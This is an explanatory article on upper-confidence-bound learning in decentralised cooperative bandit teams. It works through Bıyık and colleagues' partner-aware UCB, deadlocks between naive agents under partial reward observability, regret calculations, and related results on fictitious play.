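# Partner-aware and naive upper-confidence-bound learning in human-AI teams

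## Two learners who share one reward

A person and an AI agent often work on a task in which each controls part of an action and the result depends on both parts. If neither knows beforehand which combination works best, they have to try different ones, and each learns while the other is still learning. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learning is a standard way for a single agent to learn by trial and error. *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021) extends it to teams and compares two kinds of agents, those that predict what their partner will do and those that do not.

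The running example is a burger kitchen, which also served as the setting for a later trial with people. A person puts either the patty or the cheese on the bottom bun, a robot chooses tomato or lettuce to go next, and the customer either likes the burger or doesn't. At the start, neither the person nor the robot knows which of the four possible burgers customers like most.

### Learning alone

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown and can be learned about only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analyses a version in which each machine pays out according to its own fixed probability distribution and the player picks one machine per round. The machine with the best record so far will probably pay well,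 but the player has to try the others to learn about them and may earn less in those rounds.

Regret measures how well a player handles this trade-off: it is the expected reward lost over all rounds compared with always playing the best option. Let $\Delta_j$ be the gap between the best option's mean reward and that of option $j$, and let $n_j(T)$ be the number of times the player picks option $j$ in $T$ rounds. Then

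$$R(T) = \sum_j \Delta_j \, \mathbb{E}[n_j(T)].$$

Only two things enter the sum, how often the player picks each inferior option and how inferior that option is.

Suppose one machine gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, another does so with probability 0.6, and both otherwise give nothing. A player picks the machine with the better record in nine rounds out of ten and chooses at random in the tenth. Long after finding the better machine, the player still uses the worse one in one round out of twenty and loses an average of 0.2 each time. The total loss compared with always choosing the better machine is called regret. Here it grows linearly, by 0.01 per round, to about 1,000 after 100,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million. Auer and colleagues proved that regret grows only logarithmically under a rule called UCB1. For these two machines, their bound on it is about 461 after 100,000 rounds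 and about 553 after a million. Lai and Robbins had already shown in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically, so no rule can achieve a slower type of growth than UCB1 does.

UCB1 gives every option an index and always picks the option with the highest one. After $t$ rounds the index of option $j$ is

$$\hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_j}},$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the average reward the option has paid so far and $n_j$ is the number of times the player has tried it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the option collects tries. Suppose that after 100 rounds option A has paid 0.70 on average over 80 tries, and option B 0.55 over 20 tries. The bonus is 0.34 for A and 0.68 for B, so the indices are 1.04 and 1.23, and the player picks B despite its poorer record. If B goes on paying 0.55 on average, its index falls below A's after 19 more tries and the player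 returns to A. An option can thus have a high index because it pays well or because the player knows little about it, and more tries remove the second reason.

Bıyık and colleagues write the bonus as $\sqrt{c \log(1/\delta)/n}$, where $\delta$ sets the level of confidence and $c$ is a constant that scales exploration. They use $c = 2$ in their proof and $c = 0.025$ in most simulations. At the same $\delta$, the smaller constant cuts the bonus to about a ninth of its size in the proof, so the simulated agents explore much less.

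### Choosing a row and a column

In the two-agent version, agent 1 picks a row of a table and agent 2 picks a column. The pair of choices is a joint action, or cell, and each cell has its own fixed mean reward. In each round, the team earns 1 with a probability equal to the chosen cell's mean, and 0 otherwise. Both agents remember every past joint action, but they cannot talk to each other. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied such a common-reward game and called it a "distributed bandit problem".

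The agents choose at the same time. *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* (2023), which treats a closely related problem, identifies this as the difference from leader-follower games, in which one side moves first. Each agent learns its partner's move only after choosing its own, so it has to guess what the partner will do in that round.

Most of the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues with fixed rewards use these means:

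| | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Row 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The best joint action is (0,0), with a mean reward of 0.8. The joint action (1,1), with a mean of 0.6, is a local optimum, meaning that neither agent can improve on it alone. The mean drops to 0.4 if only agent 1 changes its row and to 0.2 if only agent 2 changes its column. To reach 0.8, both agents would have to switch at the same time, and they have no way to coordinate this.

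Game theorists call such a point a Nash equilibrium. When everyone shares one objective, it is also called "person-by-person optimal". Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025) point out in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* that this condition is weaker than team optimality, because every team optimum satisfies it but a cell can satisfy it without being a team optimum. Good will does not help the two agents here, since their interests are already identical.

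The table also shows why it helps to guess what the partner will do. Row 0 is better for agent 1 by 0.6 if agent 2 plays column 0, but row 1 is better by 0.2 if agent 2 plays column 1. Even if agent 1 knew all four means, it would need to know how likely each column was, and it would switch to row 1 once column 1 became more than 75% likely. Agent 2 would switch to column 1 once row 1 became more than 50% likely.

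Bıyık and colleagues chose these numbers because they make a difficult case, in which a team easily settles on (1,1). Such cases are not rare, though. A two-by-two table has a second local optimum exactly when its second-best cell lies diagonally opposite the best one, which happens a third of the time if the four entries are independent random numbers from the same range.

### Rewards that one agent misses

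If both agents saw every reward, they would hold the same counts and averages for the four cells, compute the same four indices, and find the same cell on top. Each could then play its own action in that cell and rely on the other to do the same. Bıyık and colleagues note that such a team reduces to a single agent facing a bandit with four options, and so has logarithmic regret. *Improved Multiplayer Bandit Algorithm for Bernoulli Rewards* (2026) relies on the same reduction for players who see a common reward but not each other's actions. It adds that the players must break ties by the same fixed rule, because with private randomness they could break the same tie differently.

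The problem becomes difficult because of what Bıyık and colleagues call partial reward observability. When the team earns a reward, agent $i$ sees it with probability $p_i$. Otherwise the agent records a zero without knowing that it missed a reward. In the kitchen, the robot's sensor misses some satisfied customers, and the robot records them as dissatisfied. Bıyık and colleagues describe the problem as simpler if an agent knows when its sensor has failed. The agent could then leave those rounds out of its averages.

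Consider an agent with $p = 0.5$ when the team plays (0,0). The team earns nothing in 20% of rounds. In another 40% it earns a reward that the agent misses. The agent therefore records a zero 60% of the time, and two thirds of those zeros were successes. Over many rounds its averages for the four cells approach half the true means:

| Joint action | True mean | Average seen with $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
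| (0,0) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (1,1) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| (0,1) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (1,0) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The cells keep the same order, so an agent with poor sight that controlled both halves of the action could still learn the best cell, but it would need longer. Auer and colleagues' bound on the number of times a player tries an inferior option grows with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between that option and the best one. Here the gap between the two best cells has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.1, which makes the bound four times as large.

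The more serious consequence for a pair of agents is that their records differ. Suppose the team has played (0,0) and (1,1) ten times each and earned eight rewards in the first cell and six in the second. Agent 1, which sees every reward, has averages of 0.8 and 0.6. Agent 2 happens to have seen three of the eight and four of the six, so its averages are 0.3 and 0.4. Both agents count actions correctly, so the two cells have equal bonuses. If these two cells have the highest indices for both agents, agent 1 prefers (0,0) and agent 2 prefers (1,1). If each agent then plays its own half of the cell it prefers, the team plays (0,1), which neither agent preferred and which has a mean of 0.4.

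Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain (2021), in *Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, classify teams whose members see different things by whether the players fail to see each other's actions, receive separate rewards, or both. In their version with visible actions, every player receives an independent draw from the same cell's distribution. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of an experiment run at several sites, where every site knows which configuration the group has deployed but measures only its own outcomes. In the setting of Bıyık and colleagues, both agents also see the actions and hold different reward records. However, the team earns a single reward, and the records differ because an agent can record a success as a failure, but never the reverse.

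### How the team's regret counts a mistake

Bıyık and colleagues define the team's reward in a round as the average of what the two agents observe, $r_t = \tfrac{1}{2} r_t^{(1)} + \tfrac{1}{2} r_t^{(2)}$, and regret as the expected shortfall of this quantity against the best joint action $a_*$:

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_t(a_*) - r_t(a_t)\big)\right].$$

Agent $i$ observes on average $p_i \mu_a$ from a cell with mean $\mu_a$. The expected team reward from that cell is therefore $\tfrac{p_1+p_2}{2}\,\mu_a$, and the regret becomes

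$$R(T) = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2} \sum_a \Delta_a \, \mathbb{E}[n_a(T)].$$

This is the ordinary bandit regret multiplied by the team's average observability. The factor is the same for every cell, so (0,0) remains the best choice. But the same mistake counts for less in a team that sees less:

| Joint action played | Reward actually lost | Regret with $p_1 = 1$, $p_2 = 0.5$ | Regret with $p_1 = 0.6$, $p_2 = 0.5$ |
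|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| (0,1) | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| (1,0) | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Two kitchens that serve the same burgers to the same customers can thus have regrets that differ by more than a quarter, only because the person in one of them overlooks more smiles. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their measure does not necessarily rise as observability falls. It is still safe for comparing algorithms at the same observability. Comparing teams with different observability requires first dividing each regret by the team's average $p$, which recovers the reward actually lost.

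### Three kinds of agent

A partner-blind UCB agent runs UCB over only its own choices, the two rows or two columns of this table, and treats its partner as part of the environment. A naive UCB agent computes an index for all four joint actions, picks the highest and plays its own half, assuming its partner will play the other half. In partner-aware UCB, the follower predicts the leader's choice from the leader's recent choices and picks its best response. The leader, which sees rewards more reliably, does not model the follower.

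Both agents in this scheme choose simultaneously, so the leader does not move first. The follower follows only in the sense that it adapts.

Bıyık and colleagues use "Naïve UCB" for the agent that expects its partner to comply and "Very Naïve UCB" for the one that ignores its partner. Their conclusion blurs this distinction by describing the naive methods as ones where "each agent disregarded others' actions", but according to their appendix, a naive agent takes its partner into account and assumes it will obey. Two such agents with different records can deadlock, each persisting with its part of a different joint action. In 1998, Claus and Boutilier drew a similar distinction between "independent learners", which ignore the other agents, and "joint action learners", which learn the value of whole joint actions. Their joint action learners also predict the partner's choice from how often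 it has made each choice before, which puts them closer to the partner-aware follower than to naive UCB.

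## How agents fail when they ignore the partner or expect compliance

Partner-blind UCB and naive UCB both apply a sound single-agent rule to a two-agent problem, and they fail in different ways. A partner-blind agent's averages depend on what its partner was doing when they were collected, and the team can settle on a second-best joint action. A naive agent keeps a separate record for every joint action, but it may keep trying indefinitely for one that its partner never helps to play.

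### Averages that depend on the partner

In the running table the joint actions (0,0), (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0) have means of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose the leader, who picks the row, plays row 0 in a fraction $q$ of rounds. A partner-blind follower keeps only two averages, one for each column. Over many rounds, column 0 appears to pay

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q,$$

and column 1 appears to pay

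$$0.4q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 - 0.2q.$$

A follower that sees only half of the rewards records half of each amount, so their ranking stays the same. The two columns look equally good at $q = 0.5$. Below that, the follower prefers column 1, although the best joint action is in column 0. At $q = 0.25$, column 0 appears to yield 0.35 and column 1 appears to yield 0.55.

The follower's estimates are accurate as long as the leader keeps to $q = 0.25$, where column 1 does yield more. But the leader is learning too, so $q$ changes. Suppose the follower tries column 0 twenty times while the leader plays row 0 a quarter of the time, and twenty more times after the leader has moved to three quarters. Column 0 averages 0.35 in the first stretch and 0.65 in the second. The combined average is 0.50, which is too low for the leader's current behaviour, and the bonus has shrunk as if all forty tries had measured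 one fixed quantity. The logarithmic bound that Auer and colleagues proved for UCB1 assumes that each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover this case.

The leader has the same difficulty if it is also partner-blind. If the follower plays column 0 in a fraction $s$ of rounds, row 0 appears to yield $0.4 + 0.4s$ and row 1 appears to yield $0.6 - 0.4s$, so the leader prefers row 0 only when $s$ is above 0.25. Each agent's choices therefore shift the other's averages. If both begin by choosing at random, row 0 looks better to the leader by 0.6 to 0.4, so the leader plays it more often. Column 0 then begins to look better to the follower, and the team can reach the better outcome, (0,0). But if $q$ falls below 0.5 while $s$ is below 0.25, the same feedback leads to (1,1).

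Bad luck in the first two rounds can keep both agents on the worse option. Suppose they both choose option 0, the better burger, in the first round and option 1 in the second. There is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that the first customer is dissatisfied and the second is satisfied. With a horizon of $T = 1000$ rounds, an exploration constant of $c = 0.025$, and $\delta = 1/T^2$, the leader's index for row 0 is then 0 plus a bonus of 0.588. If the follower settles on column 1, row 1 gives the leader an average reward of 0.6, so its index will typically stay above 0.588 for the rest of the run, though a streak of dissatisfied customers could still send the leader back to row 0.

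More exploration does not help much either, because the agents explore separately. Suppose the team has settled on (1,1) and each agent independently tries its other option in 5% of rounds. Column 0 then appears to have an average reward of 0.23, compared with 0.59 for column 1, and row 0 appears to have an average of 0.42, compared with 0.58 for row 1. The agents try their other options together in only one round out of 400. They play the best joint action in that round, but the follower only adds the result to its average for column 0, and about 95% of the tries in that average come from (1,0), the worst joint action.

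Other learning rules that ignore the partner have the same problem. *Characterizing Oblivious Common-Reward Multi-Player Bandits* (2026) analyses players who each adjust their own choice probabilities by a standard gradient rule, which raises the probability of actions that gave high rewards. It proves that, for every finite reward table, these players approach a stationary point, where the rule no longer changes their probabilities. It also shows that some tables contain suboptimal points that attract the players, so they are not guaranteed to find the best joint action.

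### Independent and joint-action learners

Claus and Boutilier made the comparison between ignoring and modelling a partner in 1998, using Q-learning instead of UCB. Their independent learner keeps a value $Q(a)$ for each of its own actions and, after receiving reward $r$, updates it by

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,(r - Q(a)),$$

where the learning rate $\lambda$ sets how far one new reward moves the estimate. Their joint-action learner keeps a value for every joint action instead, and weights these values by how often the partner has made each choice. In the running table, such a follower would learn the four means and estimate $q$, then compute $0.2 + 0.6q$ and $0.6 - 0.2q$ for itself. When the leader changes its behaviour, only the estimate of $q$ goes out of date.

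The joint-action learners' extra information helped surprisingly little. In a game with two equally good joint actions, worth 10 each, and nothing for a mismatch, both kinds of team learned to coordinate within 50 rounds, and the joint-action learners were only somewhat faster over 100 trials. Claus and Boutilier explain that both kinds of learner base their choices on much the same numbers. An independent learner's average payoff for an action already reflects how often the partner makes each choice, and a joint-action learner calculates nearly the same value.

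Both kinds also fell into traps. In a second game each player has three actions, and $k$ is a penalty:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| Row 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

Against a partner who chooses at random, rows 0 and 2 each have an expected payoff of $(10+k)/3$ and row 1 has an expected payoff of 2/3, so row 1 looks best whenever $k$ is below −8. With $k = -100$, the players are almost certain to settle on the middle cell and earn 2 per round instead of 10. Smaller penalties make this outcome less likely.

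In a third game, the "climbing game", the best joint action is worth 11, but a player who aims for it while the partner plays its middle action loses 30. The learners usually began at a joint action worth 5. One of them then raised the reward to 6 by changing its own action, and the other responded with a change that raised it to 7. They stayed there because neither player could get from 7 to 11 by changing its action alone.

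Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds of learner will almost surely reach an equilibrium if they keep trying every action but explore less and less over time. That equilibrium may not be the best one. Joint-action learners are also slow to correct their beliefs when those beliefs are based on a long history. In early experiments, beliefs based only on recent rounds worked considerably better.

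Modelling the partner is therefore not enough, because the outcome also depends on how the agent uses the model and whether both agents adapt at once. Claus and Boutilier tested this by changing how joint-action learners explore. An "optimistic" learner rated each of its actions by the best joint action it could be part of, as though the partner would always choose the matching action. In the penalty game with $k = -10$, this did badly because two joint actions were worth 10 and the players had no way to agree on one. A second version multiplied the optimistic value by the estimated probability that the partner would choose the matching action, and it reached an optimal joint action every time.

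### Expecting the partner to comply

Like an optimistic learner, a naive UCB agent acts as if its partner will comply. It plays its half of the joint action it prefers, even if its partner has rarely played the other half. This can lead to a deadlock.

With the same horizon and exploration constant as before, the bonus after $n$ plays is $0.588/\sqrt{n}$. The leader sees every reward and the follower sees half of them. After 50 rounds their records might look like this:

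| Joint action | Plays | Successes seen by leader | Leader's index | Successes seen by follower | Follower's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 20 | 16 | **0.931** | 7 | 0.481 |
| (1,1) | 10 | 6 | 0.786 | 4 | **0.586** |
| (0,1) | 10 | 4 | 0.586 | 2 | 0.386 |
| (1,0) | 10 | 2 | 0.386 | 1 | 0.286 |

The leader aims for (0,0) and plays row 0, while the follower aims for (1,1) and plays column 1. The team therefore plays (0,1), and neither agent learns anything new about the joint action it was aiming for. The indices of (0,0) and (1,1) don't change, so the team plays (0,1) again in the next round.

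With these settings, the deadlock lasts for the rest of the run. Only the index of (0,1) can change, and (0,1) lies in the row the leader already plays and the column the follower already plays. Even if a streak of successes made (0,1) the most attractive joint action for either agent, that agent would keep playing the same row or column.

Each round of deadlock loses an average of 0.4 satisfied customers, or 0.3 in the regret measure of Bıyık and colleagues. Over the remaining 950 rounds, regret adds up to 285, twice what a team stuck at (1,1) would incur. In this table, naive agents can get stuck at a worse outcome than partner-blind ones, even though they know more about the task.

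The two agents can deadlock only if they aim for joint actions that differ in both row and column. If the leader aimed for (0,0) and the follower for (0,1), the team would play (0,1), the follower's choice. The follower would learn more about that joint action and update its index, which could end the disagreement.

In the table, the follower had some bad luck, seeing only seven of sixteen successes in (0,0). But a deadlock can occur without bad luck when the follower sees fewer of the rewards than the leader. Suppose every average equals its expected value and the team has played each joint action except (0,0) ten times. At first, both agents aim for (0,0). Its bonus shrinks as they play it, and after 47 plays the follower's index for it is 0.4857, just below the 0.4858 of (1,1). The follower now aims to explore (1,1) again, but the leader still aims for (0,0), since its indices are 0.886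 for (0,0) and 0.786 for (1,1). Missing half the rewards halves the gap between the follower's two averages, but its bonuses are as large as the leader's. The follower therefore needs more evidence to rule out (1,1), but the leader no longer helps to collect it.

In Bıyık and colleagues' burger trial, the naive robot often chose a burger the team had rarely made and repeated its half until the person went along.

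### A proof of linear regret

Chang and colleagues prove that such deadlocks make regret grow linearly for at least one reward table. Their players see all actions but draw their rewards independently, and each follows the naive UCB rule.

The proof uses two players with two actions each, numbered 1 and 2. Rewards are uniform within 0.05 of each joint action's mean. The players first try every joint action once. Suppose that player 1's best result then comes from (2,1) and player 2's best result comes from (1,2). Player 1 picks row 2 and player 2 picks column 2, so they play (2,2), which is worse than the best joint action by 0.6. Whatever they learn about (2,2), player 1 stays in row 2 and player 2 stays in column 2. If this start has probability $P(B)$, regret after $T$ rounds is at least

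$$0.6 \, P(B) \, (T-4),$$

which grows in proportion to $T$ as long as $P(B)$ is above zero.

Two steps need repair, although the conclusion stands. The paper describes the bad start correctly in words but writes it as a union of two events, which requires only one of them to happen. A deadlock requires both. If player 1 ranks (2,1) highest and player 2 does too, they play (2,1) and there is no deadlock. Since the players' rewards are independent, the probability that both events happen is the product of their separate probabilities, which is positive whenever each of them is.

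The other slip is the statement that the indices of the joint actions no longer being played stay the same. The algorithm sets $\delta = 1/t^2$, so its bonuses grow with time. For a joint action tried once, the bonus is $2\sqrt{\ln t}$, which rises from 4.29 in round 100 to 6.07 in round 10,000. The players have tried each of these three joint actions exactly once, so their bonuses grow equally and the order of their indices does not change. With unequal counts, the bonus of a joint action tried less often would grow faster, which could eventually end a deadlock.

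Suppose (2,1) and (1,2) both have a mean reward of 0.9 and the other two joint actions have a mean of 0.3. Each player is equally likely to get its best first result from either of the two good joint actions. In a quarter of runs the players deadlock at (2,2), and in another quarter they make the opposite choices and deadlock at (1,1). Averaged over all runs, these early deadlocks alone reduce the reward by 0.3 per round, or about 30,000 over 100,000 rounds.

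A similar argument applies to the kitchen, where the agents' records differ because the follower misses rewards. Suppose both agents break ties in favour of whichever joint action comes first in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). They therefore begin by trying all four in that order. A deadlock follows if (0,0) succeeds and the follower misses it, the follower sees a success in (1,1), and it sees none in the other two. The probability of this is

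$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.086.$$

The leader then plays row 0 and the follower plays column 1 in every later round, with a regret of 0.3 per round. Averaged over all runs, this start adds about 0.026 to the regret per round for any exploration constant and any horizon. Deadlocks that begin later add to this.

### What would prevent a deadlock

*Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* also concludes that players with private rewards will keep miscoordinating if each follows its own index. One remedy is to agree on a procedure in advance. In *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication*, the players go through the joint actions in a fixed order. A player who is confident that the next joint action is inferior deliberately plays something else, and the others see this and also remove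 that joint action from their lists. The lists therefore always match, and regret is logarithmic.

Players can lose a lot of reward while preparing such signals. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* tests a version of the procedure with two players, two actions each and rewards that occasionally take extreme values. Over a million rounds, the procedure accumulated a regret of about 4,115, all of it in roughly the first 70,000 rounds. The regret was about 214 for players who shared their rewards and could follow a common index. A person working with a robot would also have to know the code, or a deliberate deviation would look like an ordinary mistake.

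Deadlocks also depend on learning about each joint action separately. In *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits*, Chang and Lu (2025) study a case in which every joint action has known features that change from round to round. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights that are the same for all joint actions, so any play improves a player's estimates for all of them, including the one it was aiming for. When the features are random, players with private rewards can each follow their own index and still keep regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds. Their estimates of the weights grow closer, so they disagree only in rounds where two joint actions are almost equally good.

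Chang and Lu also show that regret is again linear if an adversary chooses the features. The adversary can keep two diagonally opposite joint actions almost equal in every round and make the other two worthless, so the players keep disagreeing in a constant share of rounds.

### How the agents performed in simulations

Bıyık and colleagues simulated naive teams in which one agent saw every reward and the other saw half of them. They averaged results over 100 runs with the means from the running table and another 100 with means drawn at random between 0 and 1. In both cases, naive UCB's regret grew linearly, while partner-aware UCB's grew sublinearly.

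They found the same linear growth in regret for naive Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling is a bandit method that uses random draws instead of a bonus. The agent draws a plausible mean for each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. In the naive version, each agent draws a mean for every joint action and plays its half of the best one. Because the draws vary, the agents cannot get stuck as UCB agents do, so the linear regret needs a different explanation.

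A likely failure is that the follower stays uncertain for too long about which joint action is best. Suppose the leader has settled on (0,0), and the follower knows from its own records that (0,0) has a mean reward of 0.4 but has seen only four successes in ten plays of (1,1). If the follower began with a uniform prior over the mean of (1,1), it would draw a value above 0.4 for that action in about 53% of rounds. Ignoring the other two joint actions, it would play column 1 in each of those rounds, and the team would end up playing (0,1). The follower could learn more about (1,1) only in the rare rounds when the leader also drew a high value for it.

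Partner-blind UCB agents can fail even when every player receives every reward. Chang and colleagues simulated three players over 100,000 rounds and averaged the results over 10 runs. The players received a common reward but could not see each other's actions. Regret grew linearly when each player ran UCB over only its own options, and logarithmically when all players computed the same indices for joint actions and broke ties the same way.

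In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues added a partner-blind team to their comparison, using random means and a longer run to make the difference clearer. Partner-aware UCB did significantly better than this team too. Partner-blind agents probably do worse on a table like the running example than on the average random table, because most random tables have no second local optimum for them to settle on.

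## How partner-aware UCB predicts and follows

A partner-aware follower predicts which row the leader will play and then picks a column to go with it, instead of expecting the leader to comply. The prediction uses only the leader's past choices, which the follower always sees, so missed rewards cannot distort it.

### The follower

Like a naive agent, the follower keeps a count, an average reward and an index for every joint action. It also remembers the leader's last $W$ choices. At the start, Bıyık and colleagues set every index to infinity, so that untried joint actions take priority, and the follower treats all rows as equally likely. In each round it then takes these steps:

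1. It predicts the leader's row by drawing one of the leader's last $W$ choices at random. If the leader played row 0 in 15 of the last 25 rounds, the follower predicts row 0 with a probability of 60%.
2. It compares its indices within the predicted row and picks the column with the highest one.
3. It plays this column at the same moment as the leader plays a row.
4. It sees which row the leader really played and records a reward of 1 or 0.
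5. It updates the count, average and index of the joint action that the team played.
6. It adds the leader's row to its memory and drops the oldest one if the memory now holds more than $W$ choices.

A wrong prediction can lead the follower to choose a poor column, but it still records the result under the joint action actually played. Its averages do not depend on how often the leader plays each row, unlike those of a partner-blind agent.

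### The leader

The leader computes an index for every joint action, finds the highest one and plays its own half. It plays that row for $L$ rounds in succession, updating its records each time, and then chooses again. With $L = 1$ it makes a new choice in every round. (The published pseudocode has a small slip here. It tells the leader to choose whenever $t \bmod L = 1$, which never happens if $L = 1$.)

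The leader assumes the follower will comply. With $L = 1$ it is a naive UCB agent, so a partner-aware team differs from a naive team only in its follower.

The agents need to know their roles in advance, because a team of two leaders is a naive team. If nobody knows which agent sees rewards more reliably, Bıyık and colleagues assign the roles at random.

### Replaying the deadlock

In the earlier deadlock, the leader aimed for (0,0) and the naive follower for (1,1), so the team played (0,1) from round 51 onwards. A partner-aware follower with the same records would choose as follows:

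| Predicted row | Index for column 0 | Index for column 1 | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | **0.481** | 0.386 | Column 0 |
| Row 1 | 0.286 | **0.586** | Column 1 |

In the follower's records, (1,1) still scores higher than (0,0), by 0.586 to 0.481. But these joint actions lie in different rows, so the follower never compares them. It only needs to know the better column in each row, which its records identify correctly.

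With $W = 1$, the follower predicts that the leader will repeat its last choice. If the leader played row 0 in round 50, the follower plays column 0 in round 51 and the team reaches (0,0). If the leader played row 1 in round 50, the follower wrongly chooses column 1 in round 51, sees the leader play row 0, and joins it at (0,0) in round 52.

A longer memory can delay this. Suppose $W = 25$ and the leader played row 0 in 15 of the last 25 rounds. The follower then has a 60% chance of predicting row 0 in round 51, and this chance cannot fall while the leader keeps playing row 0. The probability that the follower predicts row 1 in four consecutive rounds is therefore at most 2.6%.

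Partner-aware UCB also removes the slower kind of deadlock, in which the follower returns to (1,1) because missed rewards have narrowed the gap between its averages. If every average equals its expected value and the team has played (0,1) ten times, the follower's index for (0,1) is 0.386. Its index for (0,0) never falls below 0.4, so it stays in column 0 as long as the leader stays in row 0.

The leader's expectation of compliance can still delay the team. Suppose the team has tried (1,0) four times and had three lucky successes, but the follower observed none of them. The leader's index for (1,0) is then 1.044, higher than the 0.931 for (0,0), so it plays row 1 and expects the follower to play column 0. The follower's index for (1,0) is only 0.294. Its average for (1,1) tends towards 0.3, so it will usually prefer column 1, and the team can spend a long time at (1,1) before the follower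 tries (1,0) again and the leader discovers its mistake. Such a start is rare because it requires both the lucky successes and the follower's failure to observe them.

### Why only one agent predicts

Bıyık and colleagues avoid having both agents predict each other because the agents could oscillate, each trying to "catch" the other's behaviour. Suppose both agents know the four means in the running table, and each responds to the other's last choice. After a round of (0,1), the leader expects column 1 and switches to row 1, while the follower expects row 0 and switches to column 0, so they play (1,0). Responding to those choices takes them back to (0,1). They keep alternating between the two worst joint actions, with an average reward of 0.3.

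Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, proved that two players who respond to each other's last $k$ choices may never coordinate, however large $k$ is. This happens when the players have similarly strong incentives towards different equilibria, and it can happen even when they share a reward. Suppose (0,0) has a mean of 0.8, (1,1) of 0.7, (0,1) of 0.6 and (1,0) of 0, and each agent responds to the other's average behaviour over the last four rounds. The leader does better with row 0 if the follower chose column 0 even once in those rounds, and the follower does better with column 1 if the leader chose row 1 even once. After playing (1,0) once, they therefore play (0,1) four times. The last four rounds then contain no column 0 or row 1, so both agents switch and play (1,0) again. They earn 0.48 per round on average and never reach (0,0) or (1,1).

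Two agents that each draw a prediction at random, as the partner-aware follower does, would escape such cycles by chance if $W$ is above 1, but they could not steer toward the better outcome. In the running table, the follower's best response to row 0 is column 0 and to row 1 is column 1, and the leader's best response to each column is the row with the same number. Once the agents have learned the means, each therefore copies one of the other's recent choices. After a run of mismatches, they are as likely to settle on (1,1) as on (0,0). A leader that compares all four joint actions can choose between these two outcomes.

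In *Learning from My Partner's Actions*, Losey, Li and colleagues (2019) had already used separate roles to solve a similar problem. They studied two robots that move a table together, where each robot can see obstacles that the other can't. If both robots interpret each other's movements, each robot's policy depends on the other's and neither can be worked out first. Losey and colleagues therefore make one robot a "speaker", which acts only on what it sees, and the other a "listener", which learns from the speaker's actions.

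The robots take turns as speaker and listener because a permanent speaker would never learn what the listener sees. Losey and colleagues give an example of a control system that becomes unstable for this reason, whatever settings the two robots use. The roles in partner-aware UCB never change, so the leader never learns about rewards that only the follower sees. If the leader sees 60% of rewards and the follower 50%, and they miss rewards independently, these make up a fifth of all rewards. Missing them does less harm in a bandit problem, where the means are fixed and the leader can learn them by itself, given more time.

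### Fictitious play

The follower's prediction resembles fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951. *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) describes it as a rule in which each player assumes the other will choose each action as often as it has in the past, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) cites a proof by Monderer and Shapley that when all players have the same interests, the frequencies of their choices approach an equilibrium. In the running table, that equilibrium could be (1,1).

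Fudenberg and Kreps give an example in which two players with the same starting beliefs mismatch in every round and earn nothing, even though their beliefs converge to an equilibrium in which both randomise. But Sela and Herreiner showed that players who remember the whole history eventually coordinate with probability one in almost every two-by-two coordination game.

Unlike fictitious play, partner-aware UCB has only one player who predicts, and this player forgets old choices. A fictitious player weighs all of the partner's possible choices by their frequencies, as do Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners, whereas the partner-aware follower draws one row and acts as if the partner were certain to choose it.

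This lowers the follower's reward somewhat against a leader who really does choose at random. Suppose the leader plays row 0 in 70% of rounds and the follower knows the means. Column 0 is then the better choice, with an average reward of 0.62, and a fictitious player would always pick it. The partner-aware follower would pick column 1 in 30% of rounds and earn about 0.57 on average. The difference disappears once the leader settles on one row. The advantage is that after each prediction, the follower faces an ordinary bandit problem over that row's columns and can apply UCB directly.

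### Models of what the partner believes

More elaborate models represent the partner's beliefs as well as its habits. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) develops one such model, the interactive POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model for planning when an agent cannot see the full state of the world. The interactive version adds possible models of the other agent to that state. "Intentional" models represent the other agent as choosing rationally, given its beliefs and preferences. Fictitious play counts as a simpler "subintentional" model, as would the follower's histogram.

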